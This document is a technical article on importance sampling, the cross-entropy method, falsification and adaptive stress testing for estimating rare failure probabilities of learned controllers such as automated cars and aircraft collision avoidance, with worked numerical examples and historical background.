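# Importance Sampling and the Cross-Entropy Method for Estimating Rare Failures of Learned Systems

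## Small failure probabilities and the idea of importance sampling

Importance sampling uses random simulation to estimate an average when the cases that affect it most are rare. The tester draws cases from an altered probability distribution that makes the important cases common, then multiplies each result by a correction factor so that the estimate still applies to the original distribution. Physicists developed the technique in the late 1940s to study radiation shields. The cross-entropy method, which dates from the late 1990s, uses simulation results to find a suitable altered distribution step by step. Engineers now apply both methods to learned systems, such as neural networks that steer cars, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

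A learned system good enough to put on the road fails rarely, perhaps once in millions of simulated runs, and nobody can work out its failure rate from its code. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, treat such a system as a black box whose logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse. The tester does know the distribution of the conditions that go into the simulation and can change it, which is all the access importance sampling needs.

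### The quantity to estimate

A simulator runs the system under test in an artificial environment. Let x denote all the random quantities in one run. In a test of automatic braking, x might include the speeds of two cars, the gap between them, the moment when the car in front brakes, and the sensor noise at every time step. The input distribution, with density p(x), is the probability distribution that the tester assumes x will follow when the system is in use.

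A failure score S(x) grows as the run comes closer to failure, and the run fails when S(x) ≥ γ, where γ is a fixed threshold. For the braking test, S could be the smallest gap during the run with its sign reversed, and γ could be zero, so that failure means contact. Write I(x) = 1 if S(x) ≥ γ and I(x) = 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

P_F = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx.

P_F depends on both the system and the input distribution p. For example, the same braking software has different failure probabilities on dry motorways and icy streets. If p describes the traffic inaccurately, no sampling technique can correct for this.

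### What it costs to count failures

The obvious approach is naive Monte Carlo: draw n conditions independently from p, run the simulator on each, and report the share of runs that fail. Each run contributes I(X), which is 1 with probability P_F and 0 otherwise. Because I² = I, the mean of I² is also P_F, so the variance of one run is P_F − P_F² = P_F(1 − P_F). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of that, and dividing it by P_F gives the relative standard error:

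√((1 − P_F) / (n · P_F)).

For small P_F, the relative standard error is close to 1/√(n · P_F), where n · P_F is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however small P_F is. At P_F = 10⁻⁷, that means n ≈ 1/(10⁻⁷ × 0.1²) = 10⁹ runs. In *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, Beh, Morio and Simatos (2026) call this number prohibitive in many practical applications. At one second per run, a billion runs would take a single processor almost 32 years. Even then, roughly a third of such estimates would miss the true P_F by more than 10%. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes nearly four billion runs.

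When the budget is far too small, no possible estimate is close to P_F. With a million runs at P_F = 10⁻⁷, the tester expects 0.1 failures. About nine times in ten, no run fails and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least one in a million, which is ten times too high. Arief and colleagues prove more generally that if P_F shrinks exponentially as γ rises, while n grows only like a power of γ, the probability that the estimate misses by more than any given fraction of P_F tends to one. Exponential shrinkage is common. For example, if the score follows a standard normal distribution, raising γ from 5.2 to 6 reduces P_F from about 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁹, so the tester needs about a hundred times as many runs for the same relative accuracy.

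### Changing the distribution and correcting for it

The tester can avoid the wait by drawing conditions from a different density q, the proposal, under which failures are common. The plain share of failures would then be far too high, so each failure at x gets a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). A condition that q makes fifty times too frequent counts for one fiftieth. The importance-sampling estimate is the average

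P̂ = (1/n) Σ I(Xᵢ) w(Xᵢ), with X₁, …, Xₙ drawn from q.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals P_F for every n. The proof takes one line. Under q, each term has mean

∫ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = P_F,

and an average of n terms that all have mean P_F has mean P_F too. The step that needs care is the cancellation of q, which is legitimate only where q(x) > 0. Hence the support condition: q must be positive wherever p is positive and the system fails.

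If q is zero on a part of the failure region that has probability m under p, no run ever lands there, and the expected value of the estimate is P_F − m. The estimate is then too low on average, which makes the system look safer than it is, and more runs do not reduce this bias. The Oxford lecture notes *Advanced Simulation Methods* state a stricter condition, that q be positive wherever p is, which covers every event. A tester of a black box has good reason to prefer this condition, because checking q only on the failure region would require knowing where the system fails.

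The weight depends only on the two input densities, and the system under test enters only through I(x). Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, a draft chapter from the RAND Corporation, thought it vital to appreciate that the weighting factor stays easy to compute even when the probability itself is hard to compute. The tester of a neural controller can therefore reweight every failure exactly without examining the network's internals.

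Unbiasedness alone does not make an estimate good. The variance of one weighted term is ∫ I(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx − P_F², and dividing by P_F² gives the relative variance:

(1/P_F²) ∫ I(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx − 1.

The number of runs needed for a relative standard error ε is this quantity divided by ε². Setting q = p gives the naive figure, (1 − P_F)/P_F. The integrand contains p²/q, so a failing condition that is fairly likely under p but very unlikely under q contributes a very large term and increases the number of runs needed.

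A one-dimensional example shows that importance sampling can greatly reduce an estimate's variance or make it infinite. Let x be a standard normal variable and let the system fail when x ≥ 5.2, so that P_F is about 10⁻⁷. If the proposal is a normal distribution of the same width centred on 5.2, half the runs fail and the relative variance drops from ten million to about 6. About 600 runs then give a 10% standard error, for which naive Monte Carlo needs a billion. If the proposal has the same centre but less than half the variance of p, the integral diverges and the estimate has infinite variance, even though half the runs still fail. Owen (2018) says in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, that importance sampling done well turns an intractable problem into an easy one, but that it can also produce infinite variance. Arief and colleagues stress that hitting the failure region more often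 does not by itself make an estimate better than naive Monte Carlo.

There is a best possible proposal. Restrict the input distribution to failures and rescale it so that it integrates to one:

q₀(x) = I(x) p(x) / P_F.

Every draw from q₀ is a failure, and the weight at every failure is p(x)/q₀(x) = P_F. All the terms in the average are therefore equal, so their variance is zero and a single run gives the exact answer. This q₀ is called the zero-variance proposal. Nobody can use it directly, because its formula contains P_F, the number the tester wants to estimate. A tester could sample from q₀ without knowing P_F, for instance by drawing from p and keeping only the failures, but could not then compute the weights. Kahn and Mann point out that a zero-variance scheme always exists, but that finding it takes at least as much computation as the original problem.

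The density q₀ is still useful as a target. Rewriting the formula above in terms of q₀ gives a relative variance of ∫ q₀(x)²/q(x) dx − 1, which is zero when q matches q₀ and grows as q becomes more different from it. Designing a proposal therefore means approximating the distribution of conditions given failure with a density that the tester can sample and evaluate.

### An example by hand

In a simple example, a test of emergency braking has only six possible conditions. Their probabilities under the input distribution are 0.600 for a dry road by day, 0.250 for a dry road at night, 0.100 for a wet road by day, 0.040 for a wet road at night, 0.009 for snow by day and 0.001 for snow at night. Unknown to the tester, the system fails only in snow at night, so P_F = 0.001.

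Naive Monte Carlo has a relative variance of 0.999/0.001 = 999 and needs 99,900 runs for a relative standard error of 10%. If the tester instead picks each condition with probability 1/6, the weight of snow at night becomes 0.001/(1/6) = 0.006. Each run then contributes 0.006 with probability 1/6 and zero otherwise, so the mean is still the true failure probability, 0.001. The variance is 0.006²/6 − 0.001² = 0.000005, and dividing by 0.001² gives a relative variance of 5, so 500 runs give the same 10% relative standard error. If 80 of them fail, the estimate is 80 × 0.006/500 = 0.00096.

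Whatever probability the proposal assigns to snow at night, the same arithmetic applies:

| Proposal's probability for snow at night | Weight of a failure | Relative variance | Runs for 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 9,999 | 999,900 |
| 0.001 (naive Monte Carlo) | 1 | 999 | 99,900 |
| 1/6 | 0.006 | 5 | 500 |
| 1/2 | 0.002 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 (zero-variance proposal) | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

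The first row shows what happens when a tester guesses wrong, for example by concentrating on wet roads. The support condition holds, so the estimate is correct on average over many tests, but the estimate from any single test of 500 runs is far off. The chance of seeing no failure is about 95%, and the estimate is then zero. In the remaining cases, a single failure with its weight of 10 gives an estimate of 0.02, which is twenty times too high.

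Spreading the runs evenly worked well here only because there were six conditions. With a thousand, an even spread would give snow at night a probability of 0.001, the same as naive Monte Carlo, and would save no runs. Realistic simulations have far more than a thousand conditions, so we have to use some knowledge of where failures lie to choose the proposal.

Kahn and Mann worked a similar example, estimating the probability that two dice total three, which is 1/18. Loading both dice so that a one and a two each come up a third of the time raises the probability of a three to 2/9. Each success then has weight 1/4, and the relative error falls by slightly more than half. Loading the dice so that only ones and twos appear makes half the throws succeed. To remove the variance altogether, they kept this loading for the first die, threw the dice in sequence, and loaded the second die to show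 a two after a one and a one after a two. Every throw then succeeds with weight 1/18. A simulated drive is also a sequence of random events, and the events that lead to a crash late in the drive depend on what happened earlier.

### From radiation shields to road vehicles

The first users of importance sampling wanted to know how much radiation gets through a thick shield. A simulated particle enters on one side, collides with atoms, and either bounces back, stops inside the material, or comes out on the far side. A good shield makes the last outcome rare, so almost none of the particles in a faithful simulation get through. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, was already using sampling for this problem in 1948, when he looked for a compromise between many simple particle histories and fewer elaborate ones (Kahn, 1948, *Particle histories for plane slabs*).

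Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found the identity in a paper that Kahn dated 14 June 1949. Gerald Goertzel, who worked on the same problem, followed a week later with a paper that concentrated on the physics. Both called the method "quota sampling". Kahn later described that name as a little misleading, because statisticians already used it for something else, and credited Goertzel with the replacement, importance sampling. Kahn and Theodore Harris used the new name in a paper for a symposium in the summer of 1949, published in 1951. They described neutrons "forced into the more important regions". According to a footnote from the same period that Andral quotes, the statistician W. Edwards Deming remarked that survey samplers had long known the method in various forms, including sampling with probability in proportion to size.

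By 1957 Kahn and Mann had listed what to exaggerate in a shielding calculation: collisions that send the particle forward, collisions in which it loses little energy, long forward jumps, short backward jumps, and survival over absorption. They applied the same idea to reactors, to the vulnerability of airfields, where the analyst simulates missiles more accurate than the real ones, and to queues, where the analyst simulates heavier traffic to produce long waits. They also noted that samples that estimate penetration well are very poor for estimating reflection, and thought it might be better to run several calculations than to compromise on one. Similarly, if a learned system drives a car, a proposal distribution built to estimate how often it collides head-on gives a poor estimate of how often it brakes for no reason.

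These early users lacked a theory of which proposal to choose. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, presented importance sampling as one of three generally useful ideas, alongside correlated samples and statistical estimation, and conceded that few theorems on optimal sampling schemes existed. An important theorem later came from statistical work on sequential tests. In such a test, the statistician adds up observations until the running sum leaves an interval, then decides according to which boundary it crossed. Wrong decisions are rare when the boundaries are far apart, so their probability is hard to estimate by simulation. Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, considered proposals that reverse the drift of the sum (exponential tilting) and identified the one that becomes optimal as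 the boundary for the wrong decision moves farther away.

This kind of theory has been applied most widely to queues and communication networks. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999), in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, trace the interest to computer systems that had to be highly reliable and to telecommunications standards that required extremely small probabilities of buffer overflow. Researchers in this area settled on standards for judging a method as the event gets rarer. An estimator has bounded relative error if its relative variance stays below a fixed limit, so the number of runs needed for a given accuracy also stays bounded. Asymptotic efficiency is weaker because it lets the relative variance grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/P_F, and naive Monte Carlo meets neither standard. Importance sampling had dramatic successes, but Glasserman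 and colleagues note that finding the right proposal usually required a mathematical analysis of how the rare event comes about, which can be very difficult for a complex model, and that a badly chosen proposal could do worse than plain simulation. The main alternative is splitting, which leaves the input distribution unchanged and, whenever a run comes closer to failure, divides it into several copies that share its weight and continue independently.

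Structural engineers faced a different version of the problem in the 1980s. Their random quantities were loads and material strengths, often only a few, but each run could require a slow calculation of how a structure deforms. They already had approximations built around the design point, the most probable combination of loads and strengths at which the structure fails. By centring the proposal there, they could check and correct those approximations with a modest number of runs.

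All of this depended on an analyst who understood the particular model. In 1997, the Israeli simulation researcher Reuven Rubinstein began developing the cross-entropy method, which depends much less on that understanding. It fits the proposal to the simulation's own samples while moving toward failure through a series of less rare events. Arief and colleagues explain that such general-purpose methods work without detailed knowledge of the model but lack a full theoretical guarantee, and users have to judge their efficiency by experiment.

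The method came to automated decision-making through aircraft collision avoidance. A collision-avoidance system advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and designers test it on simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of real air traffic. Near-collisions are rare in these simulations, and whether one occurs depends on a sequence of decisions by the software. Researchers testing automated cars followed the same pattern, fitting the input distribution to recorded traffic.

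From 2016, Ding Zhao and others applied importance sampling to road vehicles under the name "accelerated evaluation", beginning with single manoeuvres such as a lane change. Arief and colleagues put the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate of fatal crashes, and judge that it would be too expensive to show that a car beats this rate by testing it in real traffic. They also show that general-purpose importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure probability of a black box without the standard diagnostic checks revealing a problem. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, argue that existing approaches do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions in large state spaces. They let the proposal depend on the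 current state of the simulation, much as Kahn and Mann loaded the second die according to the first.

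## Choosing between searching for failures and estimating their probability

A tester who has a simulator and a failure score does not have to estimate a failure probability. Looking for a single run that fails is often cheaper, and sometimes more useful. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. In the notation used here, they are:

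- **Falsification:** find any x with S(x) ≥ γ.
- **Most-likely failure analysis:** find the x that maximises p(x) subject to S(x) ≥ γ.
- **Failure probability estimation:** compute P_F = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx.

Falsification requires knowing which inputs are possible, but not how probable they are. Most-likely failure analysis finds the failure that is most likely under p, which structural engineers call the design point. Estimating the failure probability requires summing p over all failures. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate techniques.

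### Falsification

Falsification is usually an optimisation problem. An algorithm tries some inputs, computes their failure scores, and uses those scores to pick new inputs that should score higher, until an input's score reaches γ. The score often comes from a formal requirement. If a car's speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds, S can be the highest speed in that period, with γ = 120.

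*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition between falsification tools. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. One requirement was the speed limit above, for a simulated automatic transmission. ForeSee, a tool that combines tree search with numerical optimisation, broke it in eight of ten attempts, after 473 simulations on average. Uniformly random inputs never broke it, but they broke a limit on engine speed in the same model after about eight simulations.

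*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the competition counts simulations because each one takes a lot of computation. GLLMPro, a new entrant in 2026, gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement and the scores of earlier attempts, and asks it for new inputs.

None of these results is a failure probability, and the benchmark does not define one. It allows any throttle and brake values from 0 to 100 and 0 to 325 respectively, even at the same time, but does not specify how often a driver would use them.

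### Adaptive stress testing

If the tester allows every possible disturbance, almost any system can be made to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Their method therefore looks for the most likely failure. Let x_t be the disturbance at time step t, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's manoeuvre, and let s_t be the state of the simulation. The density of a whole run is the product of the terms p(x_t | s_t), so the problem is to

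maximise Σ log p(x_t | s_t), subject to the run ending in failure.

A search agent, which is a program that learns from rewards, solves this by trial and error:

1. The agent starts the simulator from a fixed initial state.
2. At each time step it picks a disturbance, and the system under test responds. The agent's reward is log p(x_t | s_t), so unusual disturbances cost it more.
3. If the run ends in failure, the agent receives a bonus R_E. If not, it receives −d, where the miss distance d measures how far the run was from failure.
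4. The agent updates its estimates of which disturbances lead to a high total reward, and starts again.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the run with the highest total.

The bonus for reaching a failure, R_E, has to be large. Suppose one run fails and has a log-likelihood of −40, while another has a log-likelihood of −25 but misses failure by 10 feet, which subtracts 10 from its total. With R_E = 0, the totals are −40 and −35, so the near miss scores higher. With R_E = 100, they are 60 and −35, so the failure scores higher. Once the agent has found a failure, it can increase its total only by finding a more likely one.

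Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Because the agent could not work with states directly, it chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The simulator then drew the disturbance from p and returned its density. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the agent could return to any earlier point by replaying them.

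To choose seeds, the agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At a node s, it follows the seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)),

where Q is the average reward that has followed that choice, N counts visits, and c sets how much the agent explores. The second term favours seeds that it has rarely tried. On reaching a new node, the agent finishes the run with random seeds and updates Q along the path. The algorithm also adds new seeds to a node gradually as visits accumulate.

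The main experiment used 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. For each encounter, the agent ran 2,000 search iterations of up to 50 steps each, looking for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Only the pilots' own manoeuvres were random, and the pilots obeyed the first advice after five seconds.

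The search found a near-collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found none. In one near-collision, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot who obeyed the advice to climb started from below the other aircraft. In another experiment, with three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some came from conflicting coordination messages, a fault the developers already knew about and were working to fix.

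*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. It compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to pick the disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those tree search found, and it did so more efficiently.

### Why the most likely failure can be a small part of the total

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian over 20 time steps. At each step the camera misses the pedestrian with probability 0.1, independently of the other steps. The car fails to stop in two cases. If the camera misses the pedestrian at all of the last four steps, the car brakes too late. If the camera misses the pedestrian at seven or more steps in total, the tracking software discards the pedestrian as noise.

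The most likely failing run is the one in which the camera misses only the last four steps. Its probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.0000185. Any particular run with seven scattered misses has probability 0.1⁷ × 0.9¹³, which is 729 times smaller. But there are 77,520 ways to place seven misses among 20 steps, and many more ways to place eight or more. Together, the runs with at least seven misses account for 0.00239 of the total failure probability P_F, which is 0.00247.

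The most likely failing run therefore accounts for less than 1% of P_F. A perfect adaptive stress test would return that run. If engineers responded by fixing the late braking, the car would still fail 97% as often as before. Longer runs make this worse because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

When disturbances are continuous, any single run has probability zero. Lee and colleagues give a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the delay, and use such figures only as a relative measure of likelihood. To get a probability, we would have to integrate the density over all similar encounters that also fail.

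### Why a count of failures is not a rate

The number of failures a search finds depends on how extensive it is. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18% of the encounters they searched. They also quote a rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 from nearly six million random encounters with a later version of ACAS X, so reading the 18% as a failure rate would give a figure about a thousand times too high. Dividing the 18 encounters by the 200,000 search iterations gives 0.9 in 10,000, which is closer only by coincidence.

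Counts are also unreliable for comparing two systems. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X had a near-collision and the older system, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. Each search used 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each situation. They found 28 near-collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS, which is 39% more, and were reassured that random simulation also favours ACAS X. But the 28 runs came from only 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so TCAS has 120% more when situations are counted instead of runs. In the random encounters, the near-collision rate was 25% higher for TCAS. The search correctly favoured ACAS X, but the size of the difference depended on whether runs or situations were counted.

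Even random sampling gives a biased estimate if it stops at the first failure, as falsification tools do. If the first failure comes on run n and the tester reports 1/n, the average estimate is P_F · ln(1/P_F)/(1 − P_F), which is about seven times too high when P_F is 0.001.

If the inputs are discrete, the tester can add up the probabilities of the distinct failures found to get a lower bound on P_F, but this bound can be very weak. In the pedestrian example, the probabilities of a thousand different runs with exactly seven misses add up to 0.000025, about 1% of the true value.

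### How to choose

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation can cover all three tasks, because a method that learns where the failures are also finds individual failures, including the most likely one. This is a good reason to prefer estimation when it is feasible, which requires a credible input distribution and enough runs.

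If p is wrong, falsification still works, and adaptive stress testing still finds real failures of the simulated system, though it may rank them badly. An estimate of P_F, however, is fully exposed to the error in p. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in which an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another. They believe these are even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. Such a run is still worth studying, but an estimate from the same model would give it too much weight. When there is no credible p, Corso and colleagues suggest measuring how well the tests cover the input space, for instance by the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. This shows where tests are sparse, but it cannot be converted into a failure rate.

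The choice also depends on what the result is for. Engineers who want to repair a system need failures they can replay and understand. While they are still finding and fixing common faults, a precise estimate of P_F is of little use, since the next repair will change it. Deciding whether to release the system requires an estimate of the failure rate, as do some design decisions. For example, ACAS X could prevent more collisions after sudden manoeuvres by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often such manoeuvres happen.

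With only a few hundred runs of a slow simulator, search may be the only realistic option. Importance sampling can be accurate with that many runs once it has a good proposal, but Corso and colleagues point out that learning one takes many examples of failure. If a search finds no failure, however, it is unclear whether none was reachable or the algorithm missed one, as Lee and colleagues say of their own method. Random runs are more informative in this case because they put an upper bound on P_F, which passing runs from a search do not. If 3,000 independent draws from p all pass, P_F is below 0.001 with 95% confidence.

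### From search to a proposal

Search and estimation work well together if the tester keeps their samples separate. The safe procedure is to search for failures, build a proposal q that makes similar runs common, and then hold q fixed. The tester then draws new runs from q and weights each failure by p/q. The search runs help to choose q but are not included in the average.

Search runs cannot be counted as ordinary random samples when estimating P_F, because the algorithm picked them for their high scores. Suppose that in the pedestrian example a tester makes 1,000 random runs, of which two fail, and adds 1,000 search runs, of which 400 fail. The pooled failure rate is about 20%, roughly 80 times the true P_F. Pooling can also make the system look safer than the evidence supports, if the search gets stuck among safe inputs and the tester counts its runs as random passes. Weighting the search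 runs would solve the problem only if the tester knew the density from which the algorithm drew each one, and most search algorithms do not provide it.

A single failure is a poor basis for a proposal. Delecki and colleagues warn that falsification tends to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, without exploring the others. The pedestrian example shows how much this can matter:

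| Probability of a miss under the proposal | Relative variance | Runs for 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step (naive Monte Carlo) | 405 | 40,500 |
| 0.9 at the last four steps, 0.1 at the others | 370,000 | 37,000,000 |
| 0.35 at every step | 7.9 | 790 |

The second proposal imitates the most likely failure, and about two thirds of its runs fail. But it rarely produces the scattered misses that make up most of P_F, so it needs about 900 times as many runs as naive Monte Carlo for the same accuracy. More than 40% of 1,000-run tests using this proposal would give an estimate of around 0.00035, a seventh of the true value.

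Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, built a proposal by searching over driving styles. In their scenario, a human driver cuts in ahead of an automated car. They sorted the driver's behaviour into eight categories, according to whether the driver cares about distance, time to collision and speed. They then used simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective, to search for the category and settings that caused the most dangerous events. The resulting driver model has an explicit density, so it can serve as q. They report that their method was 33% faster than the cross-entropy method and about 10,000 times faster than naive Monte Carlo. However, their search objective rewards settings that produce failures often and does not include p, so the search does not favour failures that are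 likely in real traffic.

A search agent can also learn the zero-variance proposal directly. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) train an agent that estimates v(s), the probability of eventually failing from state s. The agent multiplies the original probability of each disturbance by v(next state)/v(current state), so a disturbance that doubles the risk of failure becomes twice as likely to be chosen. Because the probability of each choice is known, every step can be weighted and the agent's runs can be used in the estimate.

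In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, the method converged to the right answer after an average of 552 runs, compared with 19,306 for naive Monte Carlo. Its runs were about four times as long, so it needed about 35 times fewer runs but only about nine times fewer simulated time steps.

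## Choosing a proposal by analysis: tilting and design points

When a tester can write down the failure score, or at least compute its gradient, calculation can replace much of the search for a proposal. The usual method is to find the most probable failure and shift the input distribution to centre on it. In simple cases this cuts the number of runs from millions to hundreds, and there are proofs of how the number needed grows as failures get rarer. But the method requires far more knowledge of the system than computing the weights does, and testers of learned controllers often lack that knowledge.

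### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting multiplies the input density by an exponential factor:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s·x − λ(s)).

Here s is a vector with one entry per input. The factor exp(s·x) makes conditions more probable the further they lie in the direction of s. The function λ(s) = log ∫ exp(s·x) p(x) dx is the cumulant generating function of p, and subtracting it in the exponent makes q integrate to one. The weight is w(x) = exp(λ(s) − s·x), which shrinks as x moves in the direction of s.

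For a standard normal input, λ(s) = s²/2, and completing the square gives

exp(−x²/2) · exp(sx − s²/2) = exp(−(x − s)²/2).

The tilted density is therefore a normal density of the same width, centred on s instead of zero. In many dimensions, tilting turns a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ into one with mean m + Σs and the same covariance. To centre the proposal on a chosen point a, we set s = Σ⁻¹(a − m).

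Tilting an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of one second by s = 0.8 gives an exponential waiting time with a mean of five seconds. A heavy-tailed distribution such as the lognormal cannot be tilted towards large values, because exp(sx) grows faster than the density falls and λ(s) is infinite.

### The tail of a normal distribution

Suppose a test has one standard normal input Z and the system fails when Z ≥ 4. Then P_F = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Naive Monte Carlo has a relative variance of about 31,600 and needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative standard error of 10%.

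Tilting with s = 4 gives a normal proposal with mean 4 and variance 1, and the weight is exp(8 − 4x). Half the runs now fail. A draw of 3.2 passes and contributes zero, a draw of 4.3 contributes exp(−9.2), or about 0.0001, and a draw of 5.1 contributes about 0.000004. For the variance we need the mean square of these contributions, which is

∫ p(x) w(x) dx over x ≥ 4 = e¹⁶ · P(Z ≥ 8) = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹,

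because p(x)w(x) is e¹⁶ times a normal density centred on −4. Dividing by P_F² gives 5.51, and subtracting one gives a relative variance of 4.51. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 450 runs, 7,000 times fewer than naive Monte Carlo.

The centre only has to be roughly right. The best value, about 4.12, reduces the number of runs by only another 1%. Centring the proposal on 2 raises the number to about 5,300, and centring it on 6 raises it to about 3,200. But a centre much too far out, such as 8, raises it to about 1.1 million, because most of P_F comes from values just above 4. The proposal then rarely produces these values, and each one has a weight close to 1, as in naive Monte Carlo.

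### How the cost grows as failures get rarer

Raising the threshold γ and centring the proposal on it each time gives the following numbers of runs for a 10% relative standard error:

| Threshold γ | P_F | Naive Monte Carlo | Proposal centred on γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 74,000 | 339 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 451 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 349 million | 568 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 101 billion | 687 |

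The two standards from the study of queues, bounded relative error and asymptotic efficiency, describe this kind of growth. Write Y = I(X)w(X) for the contribution of one run. Bounded relative error then means a fixed limit on E[Y²]/P_F². An estimator is asymptotically efficient, or logarithmically efficient, if, as P_F tends to zero,

log E[Y²] / log P_F → 2.

The limit cannot exceed 2, because variance cannot be negative and so E[Y²] is at least P_F². For naive Monte Carlo, E[Y²] equals P_F, so the ratio is always 1.

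In the example, E[Y²]/P_F² is close to 1.25γ for large γ. Arief and colleagues prove that it grows in proportion to γ. The estimator is therefore logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. This hardly matters here, because going from γ = 4 to γ = 6 makes failure about 32,000 times rarer but raises the number of runs needed by only about half.

A proposal that draws x as γ plus an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1/γ does achieve bounded relative error. At γ = 4 the relative variance is about 0.01, so a single run has a relative standard error of about 10%, and the variance keeps falling as γ rises. But this proposal never produces a value below γ, so the tester must know exactly where failure begins. The shifted normal proposal also covers values below γ and still works if its centre is off.

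### Finding the design point

Structural engineers arrived at the shifted normal proposal through a geometric approximation, the first-order reliability method. The method first replaces the inputs x with independent standard normal variables u. If the inputs are independent, each is transformed separately by uᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)), where Fᵢ is the input's cumulative distribution function and Φ is that of the standard normal. For example, if reaction time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one second, a reaction time of three seconds is at the 95th percentile and becomes u = 1.65. If the inputs depend on one another, Fᵢ must be the conditional distribution function of xᵢ given the inputs before it. The transformation leaves P_F unchanged.

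The density of u depends only on the distance from the origin, so the design point is simply the failing point nearest the origin. Engineers call its distance β the reliability index. They usually find it with the Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler iteration, named after the four engineers who developed it in the 1970s. At the current point u_k, the iteration replaces the score S with its linear approximation. The approximate failure boundary is then a flat plane, and the next point is the point of that plane nearest the origin:

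u_{k+1} = [∇S(u_k)·u_k + γ − S(u_k)] / |∇S(u_k)|² · ∇S(u_k).

In an example with two inputs, the score is S(u) = u₁ + u₂ − 0.1u₁² and the threshold is γ = 4. The boundary is a parabola, and the gradient is (1 − 0.2u₁, 1). The search starts at the origin, where S = 0 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the formula gives u = (4/2)·(1, 1) = (2, 2). At this point S = 3.6 and the gradient is (0.6, 1), so the second step gives u = (3.2 + 0.4)/1.36 · (0.6, 1) = (1.588, 2.647).

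| Step | Point | Score | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 3.6 | 2.828 |
| 2 | (1.588, 2.647) | 3.983 | 3.087 |
| Limit | (1.704, 2.586) | 4 | 3.097 |

After two steps, the distance is within 0.4% of its limit. Near the design point, each step multiplies the remaining error by roughly β times the curvature of the boundary, which is 0.36 here. If that product is greater than one, the iteration does not converge, so engineers shorten the steps.

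The first-order estimate replaces the boundary with its tangent plane at the design point. The probability of lying beyond a plane at distance β from the origin is Φ(−β), which is 9.77 × 10⁻⁴ for β = 3.097. Numerical integration gives the true P_F as 8.24 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is nearly a fifth too high, because the parabola bends away from the origin and the failure region is smaller than the half-space beyond the plane. If the boundary bent towards the origin instead, the estimate would be too low, and in either case the size of the error can't be determined from the first-order calculation alone.

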